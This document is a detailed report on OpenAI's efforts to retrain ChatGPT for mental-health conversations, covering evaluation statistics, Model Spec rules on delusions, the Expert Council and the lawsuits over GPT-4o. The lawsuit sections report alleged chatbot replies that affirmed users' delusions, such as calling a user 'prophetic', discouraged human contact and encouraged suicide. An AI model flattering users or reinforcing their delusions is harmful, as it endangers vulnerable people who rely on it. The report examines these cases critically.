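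OpenAI describes the retraining as a five-step process. It maps the types of harm, looks for them in tests, real conversations and user research, and asks outside experts to review its definitions. Then it trains the model further, changes the product where needed, and measures again. The company trains and scores the model using taxonomies that describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and the replies OpenAI does and doesn't want.

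Much of the clinical knowledge came from the Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with this work. Some wrote ideal responses to mental-health prompts, while others rated the safety of replies from different models, analyzed them or gave general advice. (The network is separate from the Expert Council, the smaller group of advisers that OpenAI named in October.)

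### Three results with different baselines

OpenAI reported three improvements in how the October version handled difficult mental-health conversations:

| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in recent production traffic (real conversations) | August version of GPT-5 | An estimated 65% fewer replies that fell short of the taxonomies |
| Clinicians' ratings (n=677) | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired replies |
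| Automated scoring of more than 1,000 test conversations | August version of GPT-5 | 92% of replies complied, up from 27% |

OpenAI built the automated test around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. Partly because of this, the automated result looks the most impressive. The share of failing replies fell from about 73 percent to 7 percent, a reduction of 90 percent.

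Suppose, for example, that an old model and a new one each mishandle 10 percent of conversations, independently of each other. If a company tests both on 1,000 conversations that the old model got wrong, the old model scores zero and the new one gets about 900 right, although it is no better overall. Choosing test conversations this way can't explain all of OpenAI's improvement, since results in real traffic and clinicians' ratings improved too. But the jump from 27 to 92 percent probably overstates the gain in ordinary use, and OpenAI cautions that error rates on the test don't represent normal traffic.

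The clinicians found a smaller improvement, but their result is in some ways more informative because they have relevant training in judging the replies. It is also the only one of the three results that uses GPT-4o, the model at the center of most reported spirals, as its baseline. However, OpenAI gave only the relative change, as it did for its A/B tests of sycophancy.

Clinicians often disagreed about what counts as a good reply. Across mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they reached the same verdict 71 to 77 percent of the time, and some of that agreement would occur by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

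κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. If the clinicians approved half of all replies, C is 0.5 and κ is between 0.42 and 0.54, which is moderate. If they approved 80 percent, C is 0.68 and κ is only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI called the reliability "fair" but did not publish the share of replies that clinicians approved.

An automated grader found that the model complied with OpenAI's policy in 92 percent of cases, but two clinicians would agree on whether a reply was desirable only about three-quarters of the time. The score therefore measures how well the model follows one view of good practice, which many clinicians may not share.

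### Delusion, faith and AI consciousness in the Model Spec

On the same day, OpenAI revised its public rules for model behavior, the *Model Spec* (2025), so that a rule against encouraging self-harm also covers delusions and mania. ChatGPT should acknowledge what users feel, but it must not endorse or build on an "ungrounded belief" that could cause them distress. The rule has the highest authority, called root, so neither users nor developers can override it. The rule against sycophancy has lower authority, and a user can explicitly override it.

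In its post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI illustrated the approach with the example of a frightened user who believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. In the sample reply, ChatGPT acknowledges his fear, then tells him plainly that no aircraft or outside force can do this. It avoids arguing about what he saw in the sky. It offers breathing and grounding exercises, explains that stress can make ordinary things seem hostile, and suggests contacting a mental health professional, a friend or a crisis line. It also urges him to keep talking to ChatGPT and ends with a question, which seems unwise for someone who may already have been chatting for hours.

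In the Model Spec's examples, the recommended reply depends on the user's state. If someone calmly claims that newscasters can read his thoughts, ChatGPT should suggest coincidence and ask about times when the broadcast didn't match. If he is distressed and asks why they are targeting him, that approach isn't enough, and ChatGPT should point him to a clinician or someone he trusts. In another example, a user has gone two nights without sleep, feels close to "universal truths" and wants to fly to Iceland tomorrow. ChatGPT should encourage the user to rest and talk to a professional or a loved one. OpenAI treats a reply that provides flight options as a violation.

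The rule does not define "ungrounded," and none of its examples involves religion. Its reference to distress gives ordinary faith some protection, because the rule applies only to beliefs that are potentially harmful as well as ungrounded. Under a separate default, ChatGPT should present less mainstream religious traditions respectfully and in context. Neither provision includes a way to distinguish faith from delusion. Psychiatrists usually don't count a belief as a delusion if the person's culture or religious community shares it. That test works for a churchgoer who feels that God answers prayers, but it helps less with a user who believes that God speaks to him through ChatGPT, particularly now that he can find online communities that agree.

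Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT should by default avoid confident claims about whether it is conscious. It should not raise the subject unprompted, and if pressed, it should say that the question is debated. Both "Yes, I am conscious" and "No, I am not conscious" count as violations. OpenAI considers this default safer for people who are learning about AI. It would have ruled out many of the declarations that users reported in spring 2025, but an uncertain answer may still encourage someone who is convinced that he has awakened the software. In that case, the root rule on delusions should take priority if the model recognizes the delusion.

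OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and on October 29 it reorganized the guidance around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so offer little guidance on difficult cases. The same criticism applies to the 2025 examples on delusion, because a belief in mind-reading newscasters is a textbook symptom and much easier to judge than a divine mission revealed over hundreds of affectionate messages.

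### Longer tests and safety summaries

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide, but the test did not cover delusions. Shortly before launching GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI added tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, partly because models were already scoring near the top of its older tests.

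The scores from these simulations measure the share of individual replies, not whole conversations, that comply with OpenAI's policies. If 99 percent of replies comply and failures are independent, a conversation with 100 replies has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one that doesn't comply. Failures probably cluster, which would mean that more conversations have none but the rest have more failures each.

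For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also tried estimating failures in ordinary use. It took real conversations with identifying details removed, replaced the last reply with one from the new model, and had software label the result. This avoids the bias of a test made up of hard cases. But it can't show where the new model would have led the conversation, because the older model wrote all the earlier replies.

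OpenAI also listed connecting users to trusted contacts among its priorities in September 2025. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published on February 27, it said it would "soon" let adults name someone to be notified if the user may need support. Such a contact could help a user like Eugene Torres, whom ChatGPT had told to see less of other people. But he would have to name the contact before he got into trouble, and the system would have to recognize that he needed help.

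*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) describes the most relevant new tool, the safety summary. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about worrying things a user said earlier, and ChatGPT can consult them in later conversations when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says they are not a general memory of the user. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses increased by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates.

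On average, graders rated the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistaken note about someone's state of mind could affect how ChatGPT responds to that person in later chats.

Delusional spirals often span many conversations, and ChatGPT's memory can carry a false belief from one to the next. Safety summaries, which carry warning signs forward, would be well suited to these cases, but so far OpenAI uses them only for self-harm and harm to others. The extensions it has mentioned are to biology and cybersecurity.

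## The Expert Council, its dispute with OpenAI, and the lawsuits

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI introduced the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, the advisory group it had promised in August. It asked the council's eight members to advise on ChatGPT and on Sora, its video generator, and to help define healthy interactions with AI. Two weeks later, OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of psychosis or mania.

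### Who sat on the council

Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names the original members:

| Member | Position in October 2025 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard Medical School | Social media and young people's mental health |
| Mathilde Cerioli | everyone.AI, a nonprofit | AI and children's development |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Georgia Tech | Computational research on online technology and mental health |
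| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Hunter College, Arcade Therapeutics | Psychology, digital games for mental health |
| Sara Johansen | Stanford University | Psychiatry, digital mental health |
| David Mohr | Northwestern University | Technology for preventing and treating depression and anxiety |
| Andrew Przybylski | University of Oxford | Video games, social media and well-being |
| Robert K. Ross | Former head of The California Endowment | Pediatrics, public health and philanthropy |

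The group knew a lot about children, social media and common conditions such as depression. But none of the six biographies still on OpenAI's page in June 2026 mentions psychosis, suicide prevention or religious experience. The biographies are short and may leave out relevant research, but the lack of a recognized suicide-prevention specialist was an obvious weakness when OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine.

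In OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company assigned crisis intervention to clinicians in its Global Physician Network. This answers only part of the objection, because the council was to advise on OpenAI's broader approach, and a suicide-prevention specialist on it could also have questioned which features the company should build.

The council's role is to advise and ask questions. OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." It gave the council no power to block a launch and did not promise to publish its advice.

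OpenAI's main example of the council's influence predates the council. While developing parental controls, the company consulted several future members about which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. Their feedback shaped the tone of those alerts, which OpenAI wanted to sound caring and respectful. In February 2026, OpenAI credited the council with helping with the trusted contact feature. OpenAI had planned both features before it formed the council, so neither shows whether the advisers could change the company's decisions.

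### The adult mode dispute

Within hours of the announcement, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says he hadn't warned his staff and that the timing frustrated people inside the company. Altman had suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

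OpenAI briefed the council on its plans in January 2026, and the members reportedly all objected. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot, and said the company could end up with a "sexy suicide coach." OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

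The warning about dependence was a prediction, but OpenAI's own October estimate of emotional attachment among users gave it some basis.

At one point, OpenAI's age-prediction system misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. ChatGPT has around 100 million users under 18 each week, so about 12 million of them would pass as adults at that rate. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

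OpenAI missed its first target of December 2025 for releasing adult mode. In early March 2026 it postponed the feature again, saying it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users. Later that month it confirmed to the Financial Times that it had put the plan on hold with no release date. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* cites concerns among employees and investors, and difficulty training models that had previously avoided erotic content. OpenAI also wanted to wait for long-term research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that there was no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

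The council got the outcome it wanted, but its influence on the decision is unclear. In January, OpenAI was prepared to override the council's unanimous advice, and it dropped the plan only after staff, investors and technical problems had also impeded it. The public learned of the council's objection from a newspaper rather than from OpenAI.

By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six council members, no longer including Johansen and Przybylski, and gave no reason for the change. Johansen had joined the company by August 6, when OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quoted her as its head of mental health and well-being product policy. That job probably explains why she left the council, and it may give her more influence over ChatGPT than she had as an adviser. But she is no longer an outside adviser, and none of the six remaining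 members is described as a psychiatrist in the page's biographies. OpenAI has not explained Przybylski's departure or linked either departure to the adult mode dispute.

### The seven suits of November 2025

On November 6, 2025, lawyers from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman in California. Four concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. The plaintiffs in the other three are Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks, the recruiter who came to believe he had discovered a new mathematics.

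The lawyers summarized the cases in a memorandum filed with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). They allege that GPT-4o was defective because OpenAI designed it to foster psychological dependency. The features they blame are:

- a persistent memory that stored intimate personal details;
- mannerisms that imitated human empathy;
- heightened sycophancy, which mirrored and affirmed users' emotions;
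- persistent efforts to prolong conversations;
- round-the-clock availability, which could displace human relationships.

The lawyers' memorandum attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all seven users and to Adam Raine. This is not a court's finding, and the identical wording makes it hard to tell how central delusions were to each case.

All seven suits claim that OpenAI sold a defective product, failed to warn users, acted negligently and engaged in unfair business practices. The four suits over deaths also allege that the company broke California's law against aiding or encouraging suicide.

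On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate these suits with the Raine case and four newer ones. Coordination puts one judge in charge of evidence and pretrial disputes, although separate trials remain possible. OpenAI supported the request, while Raine's father and First County Bank, which had sued over a murder-suicide, opposed it. Murphy's order decided only how the courts would manage the cases. The proceeding might still rewrite product-liability law for AI, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that it will.

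OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment. In its February 27 update, it wrote that the initial filings often left out many of the cases' circumstances, and that it would seek only information relevant to the allegations. The point about omissions is fair, since plaintiffs choose which messages to quote in a complaint. A full transcript can reveal much more, as it did in Steven Adler's analysis of Brooks's conversations.

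### Religious delusions in later suits

Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama, began using ChatGPT in December 2024 for emails and expenses. She died in June 2025. A year later her family sued in California, alleging that GPT-4o had fed her grandiose religious delusions and encouraged her suicide. Dupré (2026), in *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman Who Walked Into Traffic*, quotes one alleged reply: "You are not delusional... You are prophetic." OpenAI did not respond to Dupré's request for comment. If the quotation is accurate and in context, ChatGPT rejected the possibility of delusion and offered a religious explanation instead.

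First County Bank, the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate, makes a similar allegation about her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself in August 2025. The bank alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose." Soelberg's estate alleges in a separate federal suit that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI failed to stop that suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but this does not establish that the suit's allegations are true.

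A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports no delusion, which suggests that religious language can lend authority to bad advice even when the user's faith is ordinary.

In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced two more suits by people who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. One plaintiff, Mariah Hill, had longed to communicate with a loved one who had died. The organization expects both suits to join the coordinated proceeding.

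In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fueled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A temporary order like this guards against immediate danger but does not settle who is liable. In the coordinated cases, families were still waiting in late 2026 to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

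### What the plaintiffs would have to prove

The plaintiffs' main claim depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a product. Strict product liability lets people recover for injuries from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless, but it traditionally covers goods rather than services or ideas. In litigation over social-media addiction, a California trial court ruled that the platforms were not products but let a negligence claim proceed. If a court ruled the same way about ChatGPT, plaintiffs who sue OpenAI on both grounds could still pursue negligence.

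California law offers two ways to prove a design defect. Plaintiffs can show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the harm. In the second case, the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A jury may consider whether a safer design was feasible and what users would have lost with it. GPT-5's lower sycophancy scores could help plaintiffs argue that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI could point to the gains in mathematics, science and coding that it would have lost by restoring an older GPT-4o.

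To prove causation, plaintiffs need to show that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm, but they don't need to show that it was the only cause. John Gruber's distinction between feeding a delusion and causing it therefore matters less in court than in medicine. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a July 2026 suit by a man who already had bipolar disorder. His illness would not automatically defeat the claim, but OpenAI could argue that he would have suffered the same harm without ChatGPT, or with a less sycophantic version of it.

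Plaintiffs also need to establish which model each person used. Their lawyers told the court that the first eight cases involved the same version of ChatGPT, but OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times. Brooks's conversations took place in May 2025, after the company withdrew the April update.

This affects how useful OpenAI's postmortems would be as evidence. Courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's statements against it, and in its May 2 post OpenAI admitted that it had no sycophancy test for launches and had overridden its testers' doubts. Those admissions could help show that OpenAI was careless with the April update, but not that the update harmed a particular person. For harm after May 2, the post may be more useful as evidence of what OpenAI knew. By then the company had publicly acknowledged that sycophancy could raise mental-health concerns, so it would struggle to argue that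 it could not have warned Madison, who died in June.

California generally bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court has allowed such evidence in strict-liability cases. A jury might therefore be able to consider OpenAI's October 2025 retraining only if the court treats ChatGPT as a product.

OpenAI has argued in a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that it could not have known would be less persuasive in a case like Brooks's, where the alleged harm developed in the conversation itself and OpenAI had tools that could have flagged it.

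OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a victim's widow's argument that the amendment does not protect the company's conduct. The question is unsettled. In an earlier case against Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, a federal judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) discusses that ruling and Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for content other people post. OpenAI would have difficulty relying on Section 230 for text its own model generated.

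### The suits by eight states

On October 14, 2026, a year to the day after OpenAI introduced the council, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company in their state courts. The states filed separate suits but coordinated them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints. Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September.

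The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced their delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped them plan violence. They also accuse the company of misleading people about how well it tests for safety, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* notes that no court has yet established any of this.

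The states rely on consumer-protection laws, which may make their case easier to win than the families'. A state can generally win by proving that a company deceived consumers, without showing that the deception made a particular person ill, so OpenAI's public statements could matter more than any single transcript. In October 2025, for example, less than two weeks before OpenAI published its estimate of psychosis and mania among users, Altman claimed that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues." The estimate didn't measure harm, so it doesn't contradict him, but a court might ask what evidence he had.

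OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that it would keep working with experts on safeguards. In the statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it cited parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and called for industry-wide rules. Of the three safeguards, only the break reminders apply to adults such as Brooks and Madison.
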